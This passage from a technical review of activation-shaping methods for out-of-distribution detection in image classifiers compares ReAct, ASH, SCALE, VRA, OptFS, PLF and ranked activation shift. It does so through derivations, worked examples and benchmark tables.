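The standard deviation σ cancels, so r depends only on γ and p. The formula applies when the percentile is above zero. Otherwise, the percentile excludes only zeros, so r is 1.

| Percentile p | r for γ = 1 | r for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 85 | 2.83 | 2.26 |
| 95 | 7.07 | 5.45 |

If ID inputs have γ = 1 and OOD inputs have γ = 0.5, then at p = 85 the top activations hold 35% of an ID input's total and 44% of an OOD input's. Pruning would therefore remove 65% of the ID input's activation and 56% of the OOD input's. Scaling would multiply ID activations by 16.9 and OOD activations by 9.6. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that scaling helps detection and pruning harms it.

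Their proof relies on rough approximations. It drops the φ(γ) term from the average activation, although that term makes up half of the average at γ = 0.5. It also replaces 1/(1 + C/γ) with 1 − C/γ, which is accurate only when C is much smaller than γ. At γ = 1 and p = 85, the true value is 0.39, but the approximation gives −0.55.

Within the model, the conclusion holds without either approximation. Differentiating the formula shows that r rises with γ whenever C is larger than φ(γ)/Φ(γ). This condition holds at every percentile above zero activation, which covers every useful percentile, so the result is stronger than the proposition.

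Detection nevertheless gets worse at very high percentiles. The more plausible of Xu and colleagues' two explanations is that r becomes unreliable because so few units lie above the percentile, only about 102 in the ResNet-50 at p = 95. They also attribute the decline partly to C, which they say falls rapidly once p passes about 95. But the formula for C gives values that rise with p, from 1.55 at p = 85 to 2.06 at p = 95 and 2.67 at p = 99.

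### When the two methods disagree

An OOD input can have a low γ because its activations vary more or are lower on average. Unlike clipping, scaling treats the two cases alike. The table shows a ceiling of 1 and p = 85 applied to the same model.

| | ID input | OOD input, wider spread | OOD input, lower centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
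| γ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average activation lost to clipping | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| r | 2.83 | 2.26 | 2.26 |

If OOD activations are more widely spread than in-distribution ones, OOD inputs lose more to clipping and gain less from scaling, which reconciles ReAct with ASH. If OOD activations instead have a lower centre, OOD inputs still gain less from scaling but also lose less to clipping, so by ReAct's argument, clipping should harm detection.

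The published version of SCALE's argument assumes that OOD activations have a lower centre than ID activations but vary by the same amount. Taken literally, that assumption would explain ASH-S but not ReAct. It does fit Dietterich and Guyer's finding that images of new classes had fewer high activations, which was hard to reconcile with clipping.

### The evidence from ImageNet

Xu and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, to check whether the values before the ReLU follow a bell curve. The average p-values, where a low value indicates a poor fit, were 0.296 for ImageNet images, 0.099 for Textures and 0.083 for iNaturalist. Xu and colleagues take any average above 0.05 as verification. That threshold is too low, because p-values would average about 0.5 if the values followed a bell curve, and an average of 0.083 can include many images that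 fail the test. The fit is also worse for all five OOD sets than for ImageNet, which matters because the argument depends on comparing ImageNet with OOD data.

The test also applies to values before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a ResNet-50 averages each unit's values over the image and passes the averages to the final layer, so the activations that SCALE multiplies may have a different distribution.

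The assumption about γ held up better. Xu and colleagues found a lower μ/σ for every OOD set than for ImageNet, and ImageNet and iNaturalist images were clearly separated in a plot of r. The method uses r directly, so this separation is more direct evidence than the fit of a bell curve, although iNaturalist is one of the easier OOD sets.

As the percentile p rose to 85, AUROC increased with scaling alone and decreased with pruning alone. ASH, which does both, lay between them. Beyond 85, scaling also got worse. On the four OOD sets from the original ReAct experiment, SCALE, which keeps the lower activations, had an average FPR95 of 20.05%, compared with 22.80% for ASH-S. On Textures, however, ASH-S did better, with 11.93% compared with 12.93% for SCALE.

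Xu and colleagues also tested r by training the ResNet-50 for ten more epochs, or passes through the data, with images with a larger r having more influence on the final layer's weights. SCALE then reached an AUROC of 84.01% on near-OOD sets, compared with 82.67% after ten ordinary extra epochs and 81.36% with the original network. About half of the improvement came from the extra training alone.

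The results for pruning conflict with those of Djurisic and colleagues, who found that ASH-P improved detection on all four of their ImageNet OOD sets. With their DenseNets, ASH-P also lowered average FPR95 from 26.55% to 23.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.45% to 64.53% on CIFAR-100.

The argument concerns how much activation each input loses, and it extends to logits only if they fall in proportion. They may not, which could explain this. An ID image may lose a large share of its activation from units with little weight for its class, so its highest logit would hardly change. An OOD image's highest logit may depend more on small contributions from many units. The explanation is plausible for ID images because the ResNet-50 classifies them almost as well with 90% of their activations deleted.

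### Linear and exponential scaling

The linear version of ASH-S multiplies by r instead of exp(r). Both versions delete the same activations, so any difference in their results comes from scaling. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, that Djurisic and colleagues found on each ImageNet OOD set with p = 90.

| OOD set | Energy, no shaping | Linear, r | Exponential, exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 23.68 | 11.49 |
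| SUN | 59.26 | 44.03 | 27.98 |
| Places | 64.92 | 54.92 | 39.78 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 24.24 | 11.93 |
| Average | 58.41 | 36.72 | 22.80 |

With pruning held fixed, switching from the linear to the exponential multiplier cut false acceptances by a further 38%, lowering FPR95 by almost 14 points. Average AUROC rose from 92.31% to 95.12%.

Logarithms show why the choice matters. When the largest logit dominates and the constants b are small, the exponential version's score is close to exp(r) times that logit. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of positive scores, so the detector in effect ranks inputs by

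log(largest logit) + r

The linear version ranks inputs by log(largest logit) + log r, which gives r less influence than the exponential version does. If an ID input has r = 2.83 and an OOD input has r = 2.26, the OOD input's largest logit would have to be 25% higher than the ID input's to tie under the linear version, and 76% higher under the exponential one.

Xu and colleagues' derivation doesn't determine whether linear or exponential scaling should work better. They express the relative increase in activation as r − 1, which is the increase under linear scaling, but SCALE multiplies by exp(r). Any multiplier that grows with r favours the input with the larger r. How strongly it should favour that input depends on how well r separates ID from OOD inputs compared with the logits. Djurisic and colleagues chose the exponential because it performed best.

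### The condition on other networks

In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) checked whether ID inputs have the higher μ/σ in the four main setups of OpenOOD, a benchmark with shared test sets and pretrained networks. Three setups use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the fourth uses a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. The condition failed in three of the four setups. Xu and colleagues had found that it holds for the ImageNet ResNet-50, so the three failures were presumably the ResNet-18 setups.

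Guglielmo and Masana also compared the shares of activation directly, using

Γ(p) = (Q_p/Q for OOD inputs) − (Q_p/Q for ID inputs)

Q is the sum of an input's activations, and Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. In the constructed example at p = 50, Γ is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A positive Γ means ID inputs have a larger r than OOD inputs, so scaling should separate the two groups and pruning should bring them closer together. A negative Γ reverses both predictions.

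In the three setups where the condition failed, Γ was negative for most percentiles but not all. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that pruning separates ID from OOD inputs better than scaling does over a broad range of p. In the rectified bell curve model, the sign of Γ can't change with p, so the change is another indication that real activations depart from that model.

The predictions reverse for an OOD input with evenly spread activations, such as (1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3). The scores below again use p = 50.

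| | ID input | OOD input with a spike | OOD input with even activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| Original energy score | 5.27 | 5.27 | 5.32 |
| After pruning (ASH-P) | 4.02 | 5.27 | 3.34 |
| After scaling (SCALE) | 23.53 | 14.27 | 32.65 |
| After both (ASH-S) | 17.93 | 14.27 | 20.33 |

Pruning gives the OOD input with even activations a lower score than the ID input, while scaling gives it a much higher one. Clipping at 2 wouldn't change its score, because none of its activations is that high.

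Real networks differ in whether OOD images have stronger or weaker top activations than ID images. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations and averaged them across images at each rank. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, OOD images had stronger top activations than ID images and weaker low ones, which is consistent with ReAct's account. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 showed the opposite pattern, and the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 networks resembled it, so they suggest that the pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

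Clipping (ReAct) and scaling (SCALE) both improved detection with the ImageNet network and worsened it with the CIFAR-10 network. With the ImageNet network, average AUROC rose from 84.03% to 87.15% with ReAct and to 90.42% with SCALE. With the CIFAR-10 network, AUROC fell from 90.00% to 89.31% with ReAct and to 85.18% with SCALE.

### Lowering some activations and raising others

Guglielmo and Masana's method replaces each activation with the average ID value for its rank, which lowers some activations and raises others. In separate tests, they also tried lowering only the activations above that average and raising only those below it. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with the plain energy score.

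| Training data | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Lowering high activations and raising low ones each helped on average in all four setups. Lowering improved AUROC on all 22 combinations of network and OOD set, and raising improved it on 17. Doing both always gave a smaller gain than the sum of the two separate gains, and on CIFAR-10 raising the low activations cancelled most of the benefit of lowering the high ones.

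This experiment lowered any activation that was unusually high for its rank, whereas pruning lowers the activations at the bottom of an input's ranking, so the result doesn't show that pruning helps. It does show that useful edits don't have to all reduce activations or all increase them.

With the ImageNet network, changing activations in both directions reduced the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores from 4.85 to 4.39, but detection still improved because the scores became less spread out. Their standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and, averaged over the OOD sets, from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images. In their argument for SCALE, Xu and colleagues reason about average activations and say little about how much the scores vary.

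### What survives of SCALE's explanation

Guglielmo and Masana report detection results for pruning alone, scaling alone and both together. All figures are average AUROC in percent, with each method at its best percentile.

| Network and training data | Energy | Pruning (ASH-P) | Scaling (SCALE) | Both (ASH-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 89.47 | 85.18 | 82.90 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 80.34 | 81.29 | 81.52 |
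| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 87.51 | 88.02 | 90.29 | 90.51 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.03 | 85.44 | 90.42 | 89.68 |

The condition on μ/σ correctly predicts that scaling helps on ImageNet and hurts on CIFAR-10. It wrongly predicts that scaling hurts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where scaling beat pruning. This may be because Γ was positive at some percentiles, and SCALE could be tuned to use one of them. The predictions for pruning were wrong on ImageNet, where pruning helped, and on CIFAR-10, where it hurt slightly.

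Xu and colleagues' claim that the benefits "derive only from scaling" is therefore too strong. Pruning alone gave small gains in three of the four setups, and adding it to scaling raised AUROC slightly in two. But wherever scaling helped, it contributed several times as much as pruning did (6.39 points versus 1.41 on ImageNet, and 2.78 versus 0.51 on ImageNet-200).

The explanation of r is more convincing. r measures how widely an input's activity is spread over the network's units, and the derivation correctly links it to μ/σ under the assumed distribution. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, where OOD images have spikier activations, this explains why both multiplying by exp(r) and clipping work. But the derivation doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs have spikier activations, and with the CIFAR-10 network they didn't. The argument also requires non-negative activations, which many newer networks don't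 have.

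## Can the shaping rule be derived rather than guessed?

Researchers arrived at ReAct, ASH and SCALE by noticing a pattern in the activations, trying a rule and measuring the result. Three other papers instead define a formula for what a good rule should achieve, then solve for the rule that achieves it best.

All three look for a shaping curve g that replaces each activation z with g(z), independently of the other activations. ReAct's curve is a straight line up to the ceiling and flat above it. ASH and SCALE have no such curve, because how they change an activation depends on the input's other activations.

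### Separating the averages

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, look for a curve that widens the gap between the average ID activation and the average OOD activation while changing ID activations as little as possible. Their curve minimises

E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD activations. The constant λ sets how much change to accept in return for a wider gap, and is unrelated to the detector's threshold. Without the first term, no curve would be best, because multiplying every activation by a larger number would always widen a positive gap.

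The solution comes from treating each activation value separately. Let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be how common the value z is among ID and OOD activations. That value adds

p_in(z)(g − z)² − 2λg(p_in(z) − p_out(z))

to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

The curve raises values more common in ID data and lowers values more common in OOD data. With λ = 0.5, it lowers a value three times as common in OOD data as in ID data by 1, and it raises no value by more than 0.5.

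Xu, Lian and colleagues estimated both densities from histograms, with ImageNet as the ID data and several OOD sets. The resulting curve lowered very low and very high activations and raised those in between. Their practical rule, variational rectified activation (VRA), copies the two reductions by setting activations below α to zero and capping those above β at β. It leaves the rest unchanged. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant γ to activations between α and β.

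VRA with α = 0 is ReAct. If ID activations cover every value that OOD activations take, no OOD distribution makes ReAct the exact solution of this problem. The ratio p_out/p_in averages 1 over ID activations, because both densities integrate to 1. The optimal curve therefore leaves the average ID activation unchanged, so if it lowers some values it must raise others. ReAct and VRA only lower values, while VRA+ also raises some, so VRA+ is closer to the derivation.

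In the constructed example, with α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the energy scores are:

| | ID input | OOD input | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.27 | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| VRA | 4.79 | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| VRA+ | 6.02 | 3.31 | 2.71 |

Zeroing low values removes the ID input's 0.5 in unit 4 but doesn't change the OOD input, which has no values between 0 and 1. VRA+ does best because it raises a 2 to 2.5 and lowers a 4.5 to 2.

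On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the FPR95 figures, in percent, show a similar pattern on two of the four sets:

| Rule | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| VRA | 15.70 | 26.94 | 37.85 | 21.47 | 25.49 |
| VRA+ | 15.48 | 23.50 | 34.62 | 19.66 | 23.31 |

VRA outperforms ReAct by almost six points on average, but the entire gain comes from Textures. On the other three sets, ReAct does slightly better, averaging 26.14% to VRA's 26.83%. VRA+ averages 24.53% on those three, so raising the middle range does seem to help.

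Xu, Lian and colleagues also calculated g* from the test data itself to see how much better an approximation could get. The average FPR95 on ImageNet fell to 3.50% with histograms of all the ID and OOD data, and was 13.09% with histograms of a random 1% of the data. They conclude that the formula is sound and that closer approximations are worth looking for. These figures probably exaggerate the room for improvement, because the histograms include the images on which the detector is tested. A single curve for all units also shouldn't need so much data, since 1% of the iNaturalist set is 100 images, which already supply 204,800 activations. The large difference between the two figures suggests that the histograms were very fine or that each unit had its own, and either could partly overfit the test images.

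### Bringing in the weights

VRA's objective counts all activations equally, but a large activation affects a logit only as much as its weight allows. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, include the weights. Later papers call their method OptFS:

1. Take the range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of ID activations and divide it into K = 100 intervals of equal width.
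2. For each image, find the class with the largest logit. In each interval, add up activation times weight for that class.
3. Average these sums over all ID images, giving a_k for interval k, and over all OOD images, giving b_k.
4. Choose a multiplier θ_k for each interval, which will apply to every activation in it.

The multipliers should maximise

Σ θ_k(a_k − b_k), with Σ θ_k² = K

This is the gap, after shaping, between the average largest logit on ID inputs and on OOD inputs, if shaping doesn't change which class has the largest logit. On the ResNet-50, shaping changed that class for 6.8% of a sample of training images. The constraint prevents the gap from being widened just by making every multiplier huge. The best multipliers are proportional to a_k − b_k.

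Zhao and colleagues then drop b_k, because OOD data are unavailable in practice, and make θ_k proportional to a_k alone. If every b_k were half of a_k, this would change nothing, since the differences between them would still be proportional to a_k. They found that the real averages come close to this. For iNaturalist, the norm of the vector of b values was 0.48 times that of the vector of a values, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors was 0.97. The angle between the vectors of simplified and exact multipliers is then about 12 degrees.

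The shortcut fails when OOD images closely resemble ID images. For ImageNet-O, a set of images selected to fool a ResNet-50, the length ratio was 0.91. Subtracting two nearly equal lists leaves a small difference that can point in almost any direction, and here it points roughly 50 degrees away from a. AUROC was 70.19% with the exact multipliers and 59.33% with the simplified ones. On the other seven OOD sets, the two versions were within 0.4 points of each other.

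The resulting curve makes low activations negative, enlarges those in the middle and shrinks high ones. Zhao and colleagues explain the sign change by noting that activations below about 0.5 tend to be multiplied by negative weights, and that these weights are more strongly negative for ID images. Flipping the sign of these activations makes their negative contributions positive, and the gain is larger for ID images. DICE also benefits from removing negative contributions, but it only sets them to zero.

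In the version that uses only ID data, high activations shrink because they are rare. This result depends on the constraint not weighting each interval by the number of ID activations in it. Suppose an average ID image has 100 activations near 1 that contribute 0.1 each to the top logit, and 5 near 4 that contribute 0.8 each. The totals are 10 and 4, so the activations near 4 get the smaller multiplier, although each contributes eight times as much. If the constraint did weight intervals by their number of activations, θ_k would be proportional to the average contribution per activation, and high activations would be enlarged most.

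With five intervals of width 1 and the constructed ID input as the training data, the ID input scores 9.17 and the OOD input 1.17. No ID activation lies between 4 and 5, so the multiplier there is zero, which removes the OOD input's 4.5. The unusually clear picture of class A, (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), loses its main activation for the same reason and scores 0.80. As with clipping, this picture wrongly scores below the OOD input.

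Ten or fewer intervals gave most of the gain on the ResNet-50, and even one improved greatly on the plain energy score. With one interval, the method leaves activations inside the range unchanged and deletes those outside it. The range on this network is 0 to 3.88, so the method mainly deletes the highest 0.1% of activations, or about two per image. This supports ReAct's premise that a few extreme activations cause much of the harm to detection.

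### Separating whole distributions

Two distributions can have the same average and still differ. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore compare whole distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They also let the rule be random. Given an activation z, the new value comes from a bell curve with centre μ(z) and a spread that also depends on z, and μ(z) plays the part of the shaping curve. The rule minimises

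−D_KL + α[I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y)]

D_KL is the sum of the divergences in both directions between the ID and OOD distributions after shaping. I is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. Z is the original activation, Z̃ is the shaped one, and Y is whether the input is ID or OOD. The bracket is an information bottleneck, which favors a shaped activation that discards detail about the original but keeps information about Y. The constant α sets how strong this compression is.

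This problem has no closed-form solution, so Mondal and colleagues start with a rule that leaves activations unchanged and improve it by gradient descent. They assume that units are independent and that ID activations follow a bell curve, then try different distributions for OOD activations.

| Assumed OOD activations | Resulting curve | Similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a higher centre, strong compression | Rises, then flattens | ReAct |
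| Bell curve with a higher centre, weak compression | Rises, then falls | OptFS |
| Laplace distribution (sharp peak, heavy tails) | Zero, then a jump and a rise, then flattens | VRA |
| Values mostly far from the ID centre (inverse Gaussian) | Much like the Laplace case | VRA |

They infer that ReAct implicitly assumes OOD activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that VRA and ASH, which delete low values, assume one with heavier tails. The three rules resemble the derived ones in shape but don't follow exactly from the objective.

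By the data-processing inequality, no function of an activation, random or otherwise, can increase the KL divergence between its ID and OOD distributions. Mondal and colleagues justify compression by saying that, without it, the rule could push the two distributions arbitrarily far apart, which this result rules out. Leaving the activation alone, or changing it reversibly, already maximises both the KL divergence and I(Z̃; Y). Only the compression term favours moving away from the original activation, so the curves reflect what can be discarded with little loss. Shaping helps a real detector because the final layer can only add up weighted activations and can't use all the information in their distribution, a limitation that this objective doesn't include.

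An assumption about OOD data does not determine the shaping curve either. In the Laplace case, ID activations have centre 0 and standard deviation 0.66, and OOD activations have centre 0 and scale 1. Near zero, the ID density is 0.60 and the OOD density is 0.50, so VRA's formula would raise activations there slightly, whereas the information-theoretic objective sets them to zero.

For practical use, Mondal and colleagues propose a piecewise linear function (PLF) with seven adjustable parameters. It has three straight segments, with a possible jump after the first, and with suitable settings it reproduces ReAct and VRA exactly. The table compares the rules on the ImageNet ResNet-50, using percentages averaged over eight OOD sets: the four from the ReAct experiment plus Species, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and handwritten digits.

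| Rule | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60.97 | 81.01 |
| ReAct | 42.29 | 86.54 |
| OptFS | 39.75 | 88.56 |
| VRA | 37.97 | 88.58 |
| PLF | 35.82 | 89.36 |
| ASH-S | 34.70 | 90.25 |

The derived curves all beat ReAct, but none beats ASH-S, which Djurisic and colleagues found by experiment. The three theories don't cover ASH-S because it has no fixed curve. OptFS is modestly better than ReAct here, though Zhao and colleagues designed it mainly to work across more kinds of network.

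### Optimal for which OOD data?

VRA's formula also works backwards. Take any curve that keeps the average ID activation the same and never adds more than λ. Then

p_out(z) = p_in(z)(1 − (g(z) − z)/λ)

is a valid OOD distribution for which that curve is optimal. ReAct qualifies once we add a small constant to make up for the average amount it removes. Its matching OOD distribution has too many activations above the ceiling, and the excess grows with height. A curve that enlarges high activations, up to some limit, can qualify too, and its matching distribution has too few of them. So a proof of optimality says little about a detector until someone defends the assumption about OOD data. The measurements by Guglielmo and Masana on different networks, where OOD images had stronger top activations in one and weaker ones in another, show that no single assumption will do.

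On one network, the choice of OOD data may matter less than this suggests. Zhao and colleagues optimised their multipliers for the ResNet-50 in separate runs with plant photographs from iNaturalist, two kinds of random noise, and no OOD data. Average FPR95 over the eight sets stayed between 41.8% and 42.4%. Fitting the multipliers to each OOD set separately gave almost no gain, except on ImageNet-O. This makes VRA's near-perfect results with known densities look even more like memorisation, although the two objectives differ. OptFS is therefore robust among sets that share a pattern, which is a weaker property than being optimal for unknown data.

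The OOD distribution is unknown, so PLF tunes its seven numbers on sample OOD images. The derivation therefore gives a family of curves, and a search picks one of them. The sample was random noise in the eight-set comparison and 1,763 photographs from OpenImage-O in a separate test on the OpenOOD benchmark. OpenImage-O also supplies one of the test sets. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi apply these curves to identifying radio transmitters from their signals in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), and they warn that a more flexible curve can overfit its tuning data. A rule with only one ceiling to tune is less prone to overfitting.

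### Giving every input the same profile

Guglielmo and Masana avoid choosing a curve or an OOD distribution. Their method, ranked activation shift (RAS), needs only some ID images, without labels:

1. Sort each ID image's activations from highest to lowest.
2. Average the sorted lists position by position. The result is a profile μ_1, μ_2, and so on, where μ_1 is the average highest activation.
3. For a new input, rank the units by activation.
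4. Give the unit with the j-th highest activation the value μ_j, then compute the score as usual.

RAS has no percentile to tune, and it can build its profile from a small sample of images that need not come from the training set. The operation is the same as histogram matching in photo editing, which gives one picture the brightness distribution of another while preserving the ranking of its pixels from dark to light.

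In the constructed example, the ID input supplies the profile (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5). Ties go to the lower-numbered unit.

| Input | Before RAS | After RAS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID input | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | 5.27 |
| OOD input with a spike | (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 2, 2) | 5.05 |
| Unusually clear picture of class A | (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | 5.27 |
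| OOD input with even activations | (1.7, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3) | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | 5.27 |

RAS ranks the clear picture above the OOD input with a spike, which clipping failed to do, but only by a small margin. Lowering the spike to 2 would by itself have brought that OOD input down to 3.00, but RAS also raises the input's other three units, which adds 2.25 back to the logit for class A. In a real network many weights are negative, so raising an inactive unit doesn't always raise the top logit.

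The OOD input with even activations gets the same score as the ID input, because its units rank in the same order by activation. For the same reason, doubling all of an input's activations wouldn't change its score. If unfamiliar images have weaker activations overall, as Dietterich and Guyer found in their network, RAS discards that evidence. But it also prevents a few extreme values from dominating the score, without using a ceiling.

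### Choosing the percentile for each input

SCALE computes r at the same percentile for every input, while AdaSCALE sets the percentile for each input separately. To do this, it slightly alters the input's unimportant pixels and measures how much the largest activations change. A larger change suggests an OOD input, so AdaSCALE sets a lower percentile, which reduces r and therefore the multiplier exp(r).

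Small changes in the percentile have large effects. The rectified bell curve model behind SCALE shows roughly how large they are, with γ = 1 for the ID input and γ = 0.5 for the OOD input.

| Percentiles | ID multiplier | OOD multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 85 for both | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| 90 for ID, 80 for OOD | 51 | 6.3 |
| 80 for ID, 90 for OOD | 9.6 | 22 |

When the stability test is right, the ratio between the multipliers rises from less than 2 to about 8. If the test is wrong about both inputs, the OOD input gets the larger multiplier, even though its r would have been smaller at any shared percentile. AdaSCALE therefore detects OOD inputs largely by their stability, and uses scaling to carry the result into the energy score.

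### Scaling activations that can be negative

The ratio r makes sense only if activations can't be negative. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, −1, −2) and p = 50. They sum to 1 and the top two sum to 4, so r is 0.25, although the activity is spread over all four units. If the last activation were −3.5 instead, r would be negative. The logit-scaling method of Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic sets negative values to zero before computing r. In this example, that gives 4/4 = 1 and ignores half of the units.

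*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses absolute values instead. The absolute values 3, 1, 1 and 2 sum to 7 and the top two sum to 5, so the new ratio, r_abs, is 1.4. The method then multiplies the original signed activations by exp(1.4) = 4.06. A ResNet-50's activations are rectified, so r_abs equals r and the change has no effect. The paper uses absolute values because, in several networks with negative activations, OOD images have unusually large values on both sides of zero, much as they have unusually large positive ones in a ResNet.

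The second part of the method looks at how much the units disagree about the predicted class. Let C_p be the sum of the contributions that raise the top logit and C_n the total size of those that lower it. The anti-coherence is

A = C_n/(C_p + C_n)

and the method multiplies the activations by exp(r_abs − λA), where λ is another constant to choose. With the example's weights for class A, (1, 1, 0.5, 1), the activations above contribute 3, 1, −0.5 and −2. C_p is 4 and C_n is 2.5, so A is 0.38. With λ = 1, the multiplier drops from 4.06 to 2.76. The original example has no negative weights or activations, so A is zero for both of its inputs and the penalty can't help to separate them.

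Since the top logit is C_p − C_n, anti-coherence measures how small that logit is relative to the total activity behind it. Two inputs can have the same logit but different anti-coherence if larger contributions cancel in one than in the other. On average, A was lower for ID images than for OOD images in all the ImageNet networks tested. The evidence for r_abs is less clear. In DeiT3-B, a vision transformer, using absolute values made the ID and OOD ratios look less separated but improved detection, so better separation can't be the only reason the method works. According to the paper, the full method matches or beats activation-shaping methods that use training data on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It computes its multiplier without training data, but the percentile and λ still have to be chosen.

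## How do the methods interact with the score and with one another?

The detector computes new logits from the edited activations and reduces them to a single number, usually the energy score. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses this score after ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE, with the temperature fixed at 1. Other scores can gain much less from the same edit, because the energy score rises with the size of the logits while MSP depends only on the differences between them.

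The table gives both scores for the constructed inputs. As before, the ceiling is 2, DICE removes half of the weights, and ASH-B and SCALE use p = 50.

| Edit | MSP, ID | MSP, OOD | Energy, ID | Energy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.977 | 0.977 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Clipping | 0.977 | 0.777 | 5.27 | 3.00 |
| DICE | 0.963 | 0.679 | 4.79 | 1.89 |
| ASH-B | 0.998 | 0.818 | 6.00 | 4.70 |
| SCALE | 0.99999995 | 0.99996 | 23.53 | 14.27 |

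Clipping separates the inputs under both scores because the OOD input's large activation raises only the logit for class A. If unit 4 had a weight of 1 for both classes, clipping it from 4.5 to 2 would lower both logits and the energy score by 2.5 but leave MSP unchanged. In a real network, an extreme activation may raise the logits of several leading classes together, in which case clipping it helps the energy score more than MSP.

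### Clipping with three scores

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct with MSP, ODIN and the energy score on the same networks. Each cell gives the average FPR95, in percent, before and after clipping.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |
| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |

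On ImageNet, clipping removed 13% of the false acceptances with MSP, 22% with ODIN and 46% with the energy score. The gains in AUROC differed much less, at 5.07, 5.29 and 6.78 points. The choice of score therefore mattered most near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered FPR95 by between two and three points with all three scores, and ODIN with clipping accepted fewer OOD images than the energy score with clipping. By FPR95, only the ImageNet results clearly support the claim by Sun and colleagues that ReAct works best with the energy score.

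ODIN's results lie between the other two on ImageNet, although it is also a softmax score. Its high temperature changes what the softmax measures. Let d_i be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class i. At temperature T, the top probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_i/T)), summed over the other classes

When T is large, exp(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T + d²/(2T²). The score then rises with

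U_1 − U_2/(2T)

where U_1 is the average gap and U_2 is the average squared gap. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger U_1. But when an ID and an OOD image have similar values of U_1, the ID image tends to have a much larger U_2, which lowers its score. A high temperature makes that second term negligible.

For example, a photograph of a dog might have a gap of 1 to "wolf" and 9 to "truck", while an OOD image has a gap of 2 to both. At T = 1, the OOD image has a higher MSP (0.787) than the dog photograph (0.731). At T = 1,000, the dog photograph has the higher MSP because its average gap is 5, compared with 2 for the OOD image.

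Sun and Li list T = 1,000 and no shift of the input for ODIN on ImageNet. With those settings, ODIN in effect ranks images by the largest logit minus the average logit. The energy score equals the largest logit minus log MSP. If each unit's weights sum to zero over the classes, as Dietterich and Guyer found in their network, the average logit is the same for every input, so the two rankings can differ only because of log MSP. That term reflects how many other classes have logits close to the largest. Four equal logits of 5, perhaps for four similar dog breeds, give an energy score of 6.39 if the other classes add almost nothing, whereas one logit of 5 gives 5. This increase might explain why the energy score gains more than ODIN from clipping on ImageNet, where many classes resemble one another, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

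### A separate temperature for each input

SCALE multiplies every activation of an input by exp(r). If the constants b are zero, this also multiplies the logits by exp(r), which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of exp(−r). In the constructed example, the temperature is 0.22 for the ID input and 0.37 for the OOD input. SCALE's temperatures are low and differ between inputs, whereas ODIN uses one high temperature for every input.

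The comparison depends on which formula for the energy score the detector uses. Liu and colleagues' general version includes the temperature twice:

T log Σ_c exp(f_c/T)

SCALE leaves out the temperature factor at the front of the general formula. Multiplying each score by that input's own temperature would undo the scaling and return both constructed inputs' scores to about 5.25. SCALE therefore depends on the differences in overall size that the general formula mostly removes.

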